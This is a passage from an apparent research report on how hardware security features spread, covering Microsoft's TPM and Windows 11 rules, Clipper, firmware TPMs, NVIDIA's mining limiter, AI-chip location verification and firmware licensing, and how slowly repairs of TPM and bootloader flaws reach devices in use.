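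Even Google's advantage would shrink under a governance rule. Google could put Titan to use quickly because it both owns the servers and checks them. A regulator would be checking Google, and would need evidence it could verify without Google's private database. Such evidence requires a published format, certificates the regulator accepts and a list of approved software, much the same things TPM attestation lacked. Caliptra could supply part of this, since its design is public and both Google and NVIDIA helped found it.

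Chinese suppliers such as Huawei also develop AI chips and software together, so they could probably add a feature about as quickly as NVIDIA. But a US export rule does not apply to chips that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells in China. Those chips would carry a governance feature only if the Chinese government or the suppliers chose to include one. Foreign inspectors would need to be able to examine the design before they trusted the feature.

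## Requirements set by platform owners and government buyers

Microsoft and the US Defense Department have both told PC makers which security hardware to include. Microsoft had far more influence, because almost every PC maker needs Windows and few depend on military orders. Since July 2016, Microsoft has required new Windows PC models to ship with TPM 2.0 switched on. Five years later, in a large sample of business workstations, only about half had a TPM that met this standard.

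A company or government can impose a feature in four ways:

| Lever | Who uses it | Stage it acts on | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification for a logo or license | Platform owner | Default-on shipment | The maker cannot sell its product as certified |
| Minimum for new software | Platform owner | Activation and replacement of older machines | The owner misses the new software and eventually security updates |
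| Purchasing rule | Large buyer | Integration, in the models that buyer wants | The seller loses that buyer's orders |
| Legal duty | Legislature or regulator | Any stage the law names | The seller faces a fine or a ban on sales |

Certification can change factory settings on new machines, but not on machines already sold. With a minimum hardware requirement for new software, owners can change a setting, buy a new machine or keep the old software. A purchasing rule covers only one buyer's orders, unless sellers find it cheaper to build one version for everyone. A law can cover every sale in a country, as China's rules on encryption algorithms did for the TPM, but it cannot add circuits to chips that lack them.

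### The TPM 2.0 rule of 2016

Microsoft's first certification deadline for TPM 2.0 was January 1, 2015, less than nine months after the finished specification came out. Microsoft then moved the general requirement to July 28, 2016, almost 19 months later and one day short of a year after Windows 10 went on sale. Microsoft does not seem to have explained the delay publicly, but the most likely reason is the late specification, since PC makers needed working modules and tested firmware before they could comply.

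Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* limits the TPM 2.0 requirement to new models and to existing models that receive a major hardware update, such as a new processor. A maker could therefore keep selling an older model without TPM 2.0. An earlier Microsoft statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices*, applied the requirement more broadly, to "all shipping devices for Windows 10". It also allowed TPMs that run as firmware inside a processor, so makers did not have to buy a separate chip.

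Many new PCs already met Microsoft's TPM 2.0 requirement. CIO's *Microsoft makes Windows 10 hardware change for PC security* reported in 2016 that the main exceptions were low-cost PCs, and that some laptops still had TPM 1.2, so the rule probably changed cheap consumer models the most. It did not affect people who built their own PCs. In 2021, Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11* found that many motherboards on sale still came with the TPM disabled.

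Nobody appears to have published the share of new PCs with TPM 2.0 just before and just after July 2016, so the rule's effect can only be illustrated. Suppose 60 percent of new PCs would have had an enabled TPM 2.0 anyway, and the rule raised this to 95 percent. If owners replaced 10 percent of all PCs each year, the rule added this much to the installed base annually:

(0.95 − 0.60) × 10 = 3.5 percentage points

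That comes to 17.5 percentage points over five years. The 60 and 95 percent figures are invented, but the calculation shows why even an effective rule changes the installed base slowly.

Servers offer a rough comparison, because Microsoft left the TPM optional for most uses of Windows Server 2016. When Lansweeper, a computer-tracking company, checked its customers' machines in 2021, about half of the workstations passed the TPM test for Windows 11, but only 1.49 percent of the physical servers did, according to the trade site My TechDecisions. Microsoft's rules cannot explain the whole difference, because business PCs commonly had TPMs before 2016, while many server makers sold the module as an optional extra.

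An even smaller share of virtual workstations, 0.23 percent, had a TPM. Administrators can add a software TPM to a virtual machine, so missing hardware was rarely the obstacle. Windows had never required a TPM, and few administrators had added one voluntarily.

### Which PCs failed the Windows 11 minimum

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would need TPM 2.0, firmware capable of Secure Boot, 4 gigabytes of memory and a processor on an approved list. With few exceptions, the list began with Intel chips from late 2017 and AMD chips from 2018. A PC sold in early 2017 could therefore meet the TPM requirement but still be ineligible for Windows 11 because of its processor.

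Microsoft's compatibility guide at first set two minimums for Windows 11. Windows 11 would not install on PCs below the "hard floor", which for the TPM was version 1.2, while Microsoft only advised against installing it on PCs below the "soft floor". Within days Microsoft removed the distinction and wrote that PCs below the specifications could not upgrade, according to *Microsoft corrects its Windows 11 minimum PC requirements, and makes us sad*. Microsoft later let people install Windows 11 manually on PCs with older processors, without guaranteeing them future updates.

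Lansweeper repeated its check in the next two years. The South African technology site htxt reports the 2022 results, and Lansweeper published those for 2023, based on about 33 million Windows devices:

| Year | Processor passed | TPM passed | TPM failed | TPM absent or off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 44.4% | About half | Over 19% | 28% |
| 2022 | 57.26% | About 65% | Over 15% | 20% |
| 2023 | 67.57% | 74.80% | Just under 9% | 16.44% |

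The modules that failed were probably older versions such as 1.2. Lansweeper did not separate PCs that needed new hardware from those that needed only a change in the firmware menu, so the last column includes both.

More PCs failed the processor test than the TPM test in all three years. In 2023, 32.43 percent failed the processor test and 25.20 percent failed the TPM test, so at least 7.23 percent had an acceptable TPM but an unsupported processor. Dropping the TPM requirement might have admitted anywhere from no additional PCs to about a quarter of all PCs, depending on how many failed both tests.

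Lansweeper's headline figure for eligible PCs, 67.57 percent, is the share that passed the processor test. This is an upper bound, because some of those PCs may have failed the TPM or memory test. If no PC failed more than one test, about 36 percent were eligible.

Lansweeper credits ordinary PC replacement for the improvement in TPM results, and the processor results fit that explanation. Companies rarely replace a PC's processor without replacing the PC, so the rise in the processor pass rate mostly reflects new machines. That rate rose by 23 points in two years, and the TPM pass rate rose by about as much. If many companies had been switching on TPMs in older PCs, the TPM pass rate should have risen faster than the processor pass rate. Lansweeper's customers may have changed between surveys, though, so small differences mean little.

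The 2021 announcement also does not appear to have greatly sped up replacement. If the share of PCs with an enabled TPM 2.0 had grown by 10 points a year from zero in July 2016, it would have reached about 52 percent in the autumn of 2021, close to what Lansweeper found. The share in July 2016 was actually above zero, so growth may have been a little slower than 10 points a year before the announcement and may have sped up modestly afterward.

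Lansweeper's first count came about seven years after the TPM 2.0 specification, and it suggests that the earlier estimate, that half of all PCs had TPM 2.0 by late 2017, was too early. But Lansweeper counted only modules that were switched on, so the hardware may have reached half of these workstations before 2021.

### The end of Windows 10 support

PC owners could avoid the Windows 11 minimum requirements for four years by staying on Windows 10. In its *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021), Microsoft promised to support Windows 10 until October 14, 2025, and called it "the right choice" for people whose PCs could not upgrade and who were not ready to buy another.

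Most businesses waited to adopt Windows 11 even when their PCs met its requirements. In 2023, up to two-thirds of Lansweeper's workstations were eligible, but only 8.35 percent of the Windows devices it tracked ran Windows 11. The share in businesses rose from about 34 percent at the start of 2025 to 60.1 percent that September, according to Dochy. Because new PCs come with Windows 11, ordinary replacement at 10 points a year would account for about 7 points of that 26-point rise. The other 19 or so came from businesses upgrading existing PCs or buying new ones sooner than usual. The approaching deadline is the most plausible cause, though Dochy also credits Microsoft's upgrade campaigns.

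The market-research firm StatCounter estimates Windows versions from visits to a sample of websites. Its figures cover home users as well as businesses:

- November 2023: 26.66 percent of Windows PCs ran Windows 11, as Neowin (2023) reported.
- November 2025, the month after support ended: 53.7 percent, with 42.7 percent still on Windows 10 (TechPlugged's *Windows 10 refuses to fade as Windows 11 adoption continues to stall*).
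- February 2026: 72.78 percent, in Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026).
- July 2026: 68.93 percent, in IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026).

The February figure was more than 10 points above January's. With roughly 1.4 billion Windows devices in use, a real change of that size would have required about 140 million PCs to switch in a month, and the later fall would have required tens of millions to switch back. Changes in StatCounter's sample are a better explanation. The long-term rise is more reliable, and Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) put Windows 11's share above 70 percent in October, five years after its launch.

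Microsoft softened its deadline with Extended Security Updates (ESU), which supplies security fixes after ordinary support ends. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* (2026) reports that personal PCs will now receive these fixes until October 12, 2027, a year later than Microsoft had planned. Owners can join free by backing up their settings to a Microsoft account, or pay $30 for up to 10 PCs. Company-managed PCs are not eligible for the consumer program.

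Businesses can buy Windows 10 updates until October 10, 2028, according to an AI-written answer on Microsoft's support forum (2026) that cites the company's lifecycle FAQ. Microsoft set the price at $61 per PC for the first year and doubles it each year. A company that keeps 1,000 old PCs for all three years would pay $427,000, more than half of it in the last year. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) names this rising cost as the main reason for the latest moves to Windows 11.

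Besides Windows 11's hardware minimum, PC prices may be keeping some people on Windows 10 while they wait for cheaper machines. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for memory chips have roughly doubled since early 2025 because manufacturers moved production to memory for AI chips, and that IDC expected device prices to rise by 10 to 20 percent through the end of 2026.

The article also puts the number of active PCs that cannot officially upgrade at about 400 million, which looks too high for mid-2026. The same article cites a 26 percent share for Windows 10, or about 364 million of 1.4 billion PCs, so every one of them would have to fail the requirements. Lansweeper's July data suggest otherwise, since few of the remaining Windows 10 devices failed, although business PCs tend to be newer than home PCs.

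A business that buys all three years of updates can keep using an ordinary edition of Windows 10 on a PC without TPM 2.0 for more than 12 years after the July 2016 rule took effect.

### The Defense Department's purchasing rule

On July 3, 2007, John Grimes, the Defense Department's chief information officer, signed a memorandum on encrypting sensitive data on laptops and other portable devices. It also required new computers bought for the department, from servers to handheld organizers, to include a TPM, version 1.2 or later, "where such technology is available".

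The exception greatly weakened the rule's influence on what companies sold. If no device of a given type came with a TPM, the department could keep buying that type, even though a firm refusal might have led a supplier to add one. The rule probably had little effect on ordinary business PCs, because the large makers had already adopted TPMs for them.

The department was also a small part of the market. If it bought a million PCs a year (an assumed figure), it accounted for less than half a percent of worldwide sales. A buyer of that size can get a feature that sellers already offer, but sellers have little reason to redesign their other products to suit that buyer.

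The department renewed the requirement in March 2014, in Instruction 8500.01 on cybersecurity. It named more kinds of device, including tablets and smartphones, and added a second condition, making the TPM mandatory only where the department's technical security guides called for it. The stated purpose was to prepare for wider use of the TPM in identifying devices and checking their integrity, so nearly seven years after the memorandum, the department was still preparing to use much of the hardware it had been buying.

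No public audit appears to show how many of the department's computers had a TPM before and after 2007, or how many used it. Neither of the two large TPM deployments that Steven Sprague named around 2011 was military. This is weak evidence, since a military customer might have preferred not to be named, but it is consistent with a rule that covered purchasing and left activation to someone else.

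### The Clipper chip

The US government tried to use its purchasing power more ambitiously in the 1990s. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but allowed investigators with legal authority to recover the key. The NSA designed the encryption method and kept it secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so neither could decrypt a call alone.

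Private buyers could choose whether to use the Clipper chip, and the government hoped that its own orders would start a market. The Attorney General planned to buy several thousand devices. AT&T, which had designed a telephone encryption device around a different chip, agreed to use Clipper instead. In February 1994 the government made the system a voluntary federal standard.

Almost no private market followed. AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, and people could already get free encryption software to which the government held no key. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a product that would let US officials decrypt their communications.

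In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. Each chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to recover the key. The receiving chip accepted the block if a 16-bit checksum, a short number used to detect errors, was correct. A random false block would pass about once in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) attempts, and a computer could try that many in less than an hour. By 1996 the government had turned to other proposals for access to keys.

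Federal buying therefore added little beyond a few thousand devices. This may show that government purchasing is a weak way to spread a feature, but the price, the secrecy and Blaze's discovery could also explain the result, although sales were already poor before Blaze published. The more basic problem was that the feature served the government against the buyer's interests, whereas a TPM at least let its owner encrypt a disk. A location check on an AI chip would be closer to Clipper, since it would mainly help someone other than the owner. The Chip Security Act would make the check a legal condition of export instead of relying on buyers to choose it.

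### Why the successful rules arrived late

Microsoft's requirements worked when makers already had most of what they needed, as with UEFI firmware before Windows 8 and TPM 2.0 by July 2016. When Microsoft set a date for TPM 2.0 before the specification was finished, the date slipped. The Clipper chip started with no established product and no private demand, and government purchase orders did not create either.

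The record probably makes rules look more effective than they are, because Microsoft talks to PC makers before it sets a deadline and can choose one they expect to meet. A rule that takes effect just as most makers are ready will look successful even if they would have added the feature a year later without it. The rules most clearly affected whether features shipped turned on. PC makers had shipped early TPMs turned off, but Microsoft required them to include Secure Boot and TPM 2.0 and to ship both turned on.

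Neither kind of Microsoft rule had much effect on hardware that people already owned. The end of Windows 10 support came closest, but it worked mainly on PCs that already had the right parts. It also depended on owners needing monthly security updates from Microsoft. A government that wants owners to replace working machines would need similar leverage over them, or would have to wait for the machines to wear out.

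## Delivering security features by firmware update

A firmware update can sometimes add a security feature to machines that people already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that an update could put a licensing system on existing AI chips within a year in the best case, compared with two to four years for a more secure version in new chips. The shorter estimate assumes that the existing chips already contain certain circuits and that their owners install the update.

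### What the silicon must already contain

Firmware can add a command, a startup check or a speed limit to a chip already sold, but not new circuits. A security feature that arrives later usually needs four things in the chip from the start:

- A protected processor, or a protected mode of the main one, where the owner's software cannot alter the feature.
- A unique key, which the chip needs for attestation.
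- A signature check, so that the chip runs only its maker's firmware.
- A version counter that can only go up, so that the owner cannot return to firmware from before the feature existed.

If the counter stands at c, the chip runs firmware version v only if:

v has a valid signature and v ≥ c

Suppose version 8 of a chip's firmware adds a location check. An owner who dislikes the check could reinstall version 7, which still has a valid signature, unless the update also raised the chip's anti-rollback counter to 8. If the maker later finds a flaw in version 8, chips can keep running it until their owners install version 9 and raise the counter again.

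Petrie concluded from an NVIDIA product brief that the H100 has the signature check, the protection against installing old firmware and the secure memory that the counter needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the same brief but says the protection against old firmware is probably too weak, so new chips might be necessary. NVIDIA publishes too little about the design for outsiders to tell which assessment is right.

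A chipmaker can include all four parts before anyone has decided what the later feature should do. If it leaves one out, the feature may have to wait for another generation of chips.

### TPMs that run as firmware

A firmware TPM is a program that answers the same commands as a TPM chip but runs in a protected part of the computer's existing silicon. Intel has offered one since 2013, in the management controller that accompanies its processors. AMD's runs on the security processor inside its chips. Arm-based devices run theirs in the secure world of TrustZone, Arm's older system of separate normal and secure worlds.

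*fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2016) describes the firmware TPM that Microsoft wrote for TrustZone. It was the first implementation of TPM 2.0 in hardware or software, and Microsoft used it in all Arm-based mobile devices that ran Windows. Those included the first Surface tablets, which went on sale in October 2012, so TPM 2.0 probably reached buyers about 18 months before the committee published the finished specification.

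TrustZone protects running programs and their memory, but its specification does not cover secure storage or random numbers, and a TPM needs both. Microsoft therefore required device makers to supply three pieces of hardware:

1. Fuses that hold a secret unique to the device and that only the secure world can read.
2. Storage with a protected area that counts every write and checks it with a secret key, so that an attacker cannot put back an old copy of the TPM's data.
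3. A source of random numbers under the secure world's control.

Microsoft calls the result a "software-only" TPM, but no update could have put it on a tablet that lacked these parts.

The designers used software to work around other gaps. Creating an encryption key could take more than ten seconds on early tablets, long enough to make the operating system unstable. The firmware TPM therefore pauses partway through and resumes when the operating system calls it again.

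Wrong PIN guesses were harder to handle. A TPM counts them and locks itself after a few, but for a short time during startup a tablet cannot save the count, because the firmware has shut down its storage driver and Windows has not yet loaded its own. A thief could guess during that time and then restart the tablet to erase the count. To prevent this, Microsoft's program sets a flag in storage beforehand and clears it once Windows has loaded. If the flag is still set at the next start, the TPM locks itself, typically for several minutes, even if the tablet restarted only because its battery had died.

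Raj and colleagues found that even the slowest of their four firmware TPMs was 2.4 to 15 times faster than the fastest of three separate chips, depending on the command. Like Pluton, a firmware TPM also has no exposed wiring for an attacker to tap. But it keeps its secrets in the device's ordinary memory, which someone with physical access may be able to read. An attacker would have to open up a separate chip to get at its secrets.

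Firmware TPMs made Windows 11's TPM requirement much easier to meet. Most processors on Microsoft's approved list could already run one, so owners of PCs without a TPM chip often only had to turn on a setting, usually labeled PTT on Intel machines and fTPM on AMD ones. In 2021 motherboard makers also began releasing firmware updates that turned this setting on by default. These updates worked quickly because Intel and AMD had built the necessary hardware into their processors years earlier.

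Raj and colleagues report that at least one manufacturer released firmware that let a discrete TPM 1.2 chip run version 2.0 as well. Owners of those chips could get the stronger hash function without new hardware, though nobody appears to have counted how many did.

Only a company with access to a chip's protected firmware can add a feature to it. Most makers of Arm-based chips refused to give outsiders that access, which Raj and colleagues say seriously slowed the adoption of TrustZone. A regulator that wanted a new feature in AI chips would likewise need the chipmaker to write it, or at least to sign it.

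### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Unlike a firmware TPM, which owners had a reason to want, Lite Hash Rate was a restriction that many owners had a reason to remove. NVIDIA put it on gaming graphics cards when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many that gamers could not find them. In February 2021 NVIDIA introduced the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved its mining speed. The driver checked for signs of mining, and the driver, firmware and chip checked one another to stop owners from removing the limit.

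In May 2021 NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made cards of three other models. It did not apply the limit to cards people already owned, and those owners would have had little reason to install an update that slowed their cards.

The limit began to fail in March 2021, when NVIDIA mistakenly released a test driver that lifted it on some cards. By August, mining software could run limited cards at about 70 percent of full speed, and by May 2022 it could run them at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and NVIDIA's drivers stopped applying the limit around October 2022, 20 months after its introduction.

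The limit therefore slowed mining to some degree for 15 months, although thousands of people who had the cards could earn money by defeating it. Owners of smuggled AI chips would have a similar motive and probably more money. Petrie thinks a licensing system would be simpler to write than the mining limit because it would not have to recognize what the chip is working on. That should shorten development, but it would not make the chip harder to attack.

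### How response times limit a chip's possible location

A location check can use the time a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign with its unique key, as in attestation, and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometers is at most:

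d ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150t

If a chip's answer arrives after a round trip of one millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber travel only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, according to *AI compute governance*, so the practical limit is closer to 100 kilometers. The 150-kilometer limit is safer for a checker because a radio link can be faster than fiber.

Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data center in Singapore, and a landmark there gets an answer from it in 2 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 300 kilometers of the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in China.

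A slow answer proves much less, because congestion or an indirect route can delay a message, and an owner can delay it on purpose. The chip's own computation also adds delay. If signing took 5 milliseconds, the distance limit would widen by 750 kilometers, so designers would want to keep slow calculations out of the timed part of the exchange.

Several landmarks together can narrow the area. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision at about 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, gives about 50 miles (80 kilometers). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of 20 miles at best. All but the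 coarsest of these would distinguish Singapore from China, but a chip in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border, would be harder to place.

The more precise estimates also have a weakness that the 150-kilometer rule does not. They assume that data travels at the typical speed of internet traffic, which is well below the speed of light, so an owner with a faster private fiber line could make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is.

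Researchers have already built a simple version of location verification for the H100. It used servers rented from Google, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a first system would not need its own network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the firmware work at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the whole system could take as little as six months to set up.

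The location check locates whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key and use a computer in a permitted country to respond in place of a chip in a forbidden one. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead, which worked with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key, which requires new hardware. In one version of that design, the chip measures its own distance from landmarks and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

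### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

By May 2025 NVIDIA had acknowledged that it could develop a system to report limited information, including location, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). In December 2025 it announced optional, customer-installed software for monitoring GPUs. The software can read information from a GPU but cannot change how the GPU works, and NVIDIA stressed that its GPUs have no kill switches.

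The announcement did not mention using response times to check location. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* relayed a Reuters report that the software would use the GPUs' confidential computing functions and the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers to estimate which country the GPUs were in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that NVIDIA had so far shown the location function only in private.

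NVIDIA made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, free of charge. It monitors data such as temperature on Hopper chips, including the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. NVIDIA supports attestation, which lets a chip prove its identity, only on the two newer generations. The H100 probably has the hardware for it, since it can sign reports in confidential mode and researchers have used one for a location check.

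On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence at non-US neoclouds, which are companies that rent out GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, will use the records in audits. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the chips covered or say what would happen to a company that refused. Some buyers may comply anyway. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at one NVIDIA partner said the partner would gladly install the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

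The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then. NVIDIA sells millions of data-center GPUs a year, so this is probably at most a few percent of those in use. The software reached general release about a year after NVIDIA's acknowledgment, but most owners had not installed it six months later.

A smuggler has no reason to install the firmware update, so the useful signal may be the lack of a response from a chip that should be sending one. Detecting this requires a register of who bought each chip and where it should be. Even then, a chip that doesn't respond might be broken, in a warehouse or on an isolated network. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following up suspicious results with video or on-site inspections.

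### Licenses in firmware

Petrie's proposal would make silence costly to the chip's owner, because a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new license. Each license is a small file with the chip's identity, a serial number, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's signature. The chip would handle it as follows:

1. At startup, the firmware looks for a license with a valid signature and the right chip identity.
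2. It checks that the serial number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
3. It records the number permanently, so that the owner cannot use the license twice.
4. It subtracts clock cycles while the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives another license.

The owner can fetch licenses by any means, even email, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about six and a half days at 1.75 billion cycles a second, close to an H100's clock speed.

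The permanent record could limit how short the licenses can be. Petrie suggests storing it in unused fuses, of which a chip might have only tens or hundreds. If each license used up one of 100 fuses and the chip had to last five years, each license would have to cover at least 18 days. A regulator that discovered smuggling might then have to wait more than two weeks for the chip to stop. Alternatively, the chip could request fresh permission every time it starts, but this makes the system more complex.

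Petrie estimates three months for a working demonstration and six for a sturdier version, but calls these figures rough because the details of AI chips are not public. Petrie also acknowledges that owners could attack the hardware physically, save up licenses or exploit a flaw in any firmware version the chip still accepts. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licenses at will.

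There is no sign that NVIDIA plans such a system, and the Chip Security Act would not require one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the bill's text rules out interpreting it to require kill switches or other mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions.

### Reaching chips already sold

A chipmaker can install new firmware on every chip it sells from a certain date, but it needs owners' help with the rest. If n is the share of chips in use that were sold after that date and u is the share of older chips whose owners install the update, the feature reaches:

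n + u(1 − n)

Suppose 30 percent of chips are new and ship with the feature. If owners update 80 percent of the older ones, the feature reaches 86 percent of all chips. If they update only 10 percent, it reaches 37 percent, and most of that coverage comes from new sales, as it would with a hardware feature.

Owners of firmware TPMs changed a setting because they wanted Windows 11. A governance feature offers AI chip owners no such benefit, so Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Those incentives suit a large cloud company that will need more chips next year, but they have little effect on someone who bought smuggled chips, has no valid warranty and does not expect NVIDIA's approval. A feature could therefore reach 86 percent of all chips within months and still miss most of the chips that the rule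 targets.

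## How long it takes to repair security hardware in the field

Security hardware can ship years before anyone should rely on it, because some flaws come to light only after the product is in use. Researchers told TPM makers about serious flaws in 2017 and 2019, and the makers had fixes ready four to nine months later. Deployment times for repairs varied far more. Estonians updated about 330,000 flawed identity cards in five weeks. Microsoft began offering a block on flawed Windows bootloaders in May 2023 and in 2026 still left the last steps to administrators.

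### Weak keys from certified chips

An RSA key pair is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In January 2017, researchers discovered that they could work out private keys made by a widely used Infineon software library. They told Infineon on February 1 and announced the flaw, which they named ROCA, in mid-October. Qualys, a security company, notes that the flaw affected products from 2012 onward that had passed two demanding security certifications, the US government's FIPS 140-2 and the international Common Criteria scheme.

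According to Synopsys, millions of smartcards, TPMs and other devices were affected. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought there could be 100 to 1,000 times as many.

Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had already released updates or instructions when the researchers announced the flaw, according to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, the research group's own page. For a TPM, though, new firmware was only half of the repair. It stopped the module from making more weak keys but did not strengthen the ones it had already made. The owner of a laptop with an encrypted disk had to work in this order:

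1. Save a recovery key and suspend the disk encryption.
2. Install the new TPM firmware.
3. Clear the TPM, which deletes the old keys, and have it make new ones.
4. Turn the encryption back on, so that the new keys protect the disk.

An owner who generated new keys before updating the firmware would have made another weak set. If a company had issued certificates for the old keys, it had to revoke them and issue new ones. Nobody appears to have published how many TPM owners completed these steps.

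Estonia's identity cards, which people use to sign documents and log in to public services, are much better documented. The state learned of the flaw in August 2017, and it affected about 800,000 cards, held by more than half of the population, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), from the country's information system authority (RIA). The oldest affected cards had been in use since October 2014. After learning of the flaw, Estonia kept issuing flawed cards for about two months, until October 25, 2017.

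The cabinet decided on November 2 to suspend the cards' certificates, a few days after the researchers published their full method (ERR News' *President Kaljulaid*). The suspension covered 760,000 cards and began the following night. During the first weekend, only the roughly 35,000 people who needed the card for work could renew it, and the health minister warned of disruption in hospitals (ID.ee).

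Estonia could repair the cards without replacing them. The authority and several companies wrote an update that switched the cards from RSA to another public-key method, which the chips already supported. Cardholders could install the update from home or at a police service point. By December 8, they had updated about 330,000 cards, or 43 percent of the number suspended.

That was about 9,400 cards a day. At that pace, Estonians would have finished by late January 2018, but many had still not renewed by the March 31 deadline, and the government revoked their certificates. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* suggests that this was because many of the unrenewed cards belonged to people who did not use them online. Those cards remained valid as identity and travel documents.

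Someone who received a card in October 2014 and updated it in December 2017 did not have a trustworthy signature until more than three years after the card was issued.

### Two repair paths for TPM-Fail

A TPM is supposed to keep its private keys inside the module. In 2019 researchers showed that an attacker could recover signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics by measuring how long they took to sign, and could then forge signatures. The flaws are together called TPM-Fail.

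The researchers told Intel about the flaw on February 1, 2019. Intel traced it to an outdated copy of its own cryptographic library and released new firmware on November 12, the day the researchers went public. STMicroelectronics learned of its flaw on May 15, and by September 12 the researchers had tested a corrected version of the chip's firmware. Intel took just over nine months and STMicroelectronics about four. Running Intel's TPM as firmware inside a larger system did not make it quicker to repair.

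Both fixes then had to pass through the companies that built the computers. Intel's was part of an update for its processors' management controller. The STMicroelectronics chip needed separate firmware, which HP and Lenovo released after the public announcement. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-11090* referred Linux customers to their hardware vendors for the fix because Red Hat did not distribute TPM firmware. There appears to be no count of the machines that received either update.

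In the ROCA case, Infineon's library had made weak keys, so owners had to replace all of them. The TPM-Fail keys were strong, but an attacker might have copied them before the update, so any owner who could not rule that out also needed new keys.

Certification had not prevented either problem. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed both FIPS 140-2 and a Common Criteria evaluation written for TPMs. *TPM-FAIL: TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (2019) concluded that such testing "may miss attacks that have explicitly been checked for". A certificate shows that a laboratory examined a design, but reliable use may not begin until several years after the certification date.

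### Why a bootloader is hard to block

Secure Boot accepts old signed bootloaders, so a fix doesn't protect a PC until the flawed version is on that PC's list of blocked software, the dbx. But a PC that still uses the flawed version won't start once that version is blocked.

In July 2020, researchers announced BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader that most Linux systems use. It let attackers run unapproved code before the operating system loaded, despite Secure Boot. Linux developers released corrected versions at once, and that August *Updating Secure Boot dbx with fwupd and the LVFS* (Hughes, 2020) described a way to send Linux PCs new lists of software for Secure Boot to block. Microsoft did not send the update blocking the flawed versions to Windows PCs in general until August 2022, about two years after the announcement.

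The list was also running out of room. Blocking BootHole took 150 hashes and three certificates, which used about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically reserve for the dbx. Two more incidents of that size would have nearly filled it. *UEFI virtual machine firmware hardening through snapshots and attack surface reduction* (2021) attributes this to the design of Secure Boot, which can block a particular file or a whole certificate but not all versions older than a given one. In 2021 Linux developers added version numbers to their bootloaders so that one short entry could block all earlier releases.

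BlackLotus created a larger problem for Microsoft because the malware used old Windows bootloaders. Microsoft had corrected the original flaw in January 2022, but the old copies carried signatures from the same 2011 certificate as every other Windows bootloader. Blocking that certificate would stop the malware, along with any PC that had not yet changed to a newly signed bootloader. Administrators therefore have to make four changes in a fixed order, as the trade blog System Center Dudes explains:

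1. Add Microsoft's 2023 certificate to the list of accepted signers.
2. Install a Windows bootloader signed under that certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.
4. Set a minimum version number, so that the PC will also reject outdated bootloaders signed under the new certificate.

After the third change, old installation discs and recovery drives may no longer start. Red Hat says the Linux updater for the forbidden list first checks the PC for affected bootloaders and does not install the update if it finds one.

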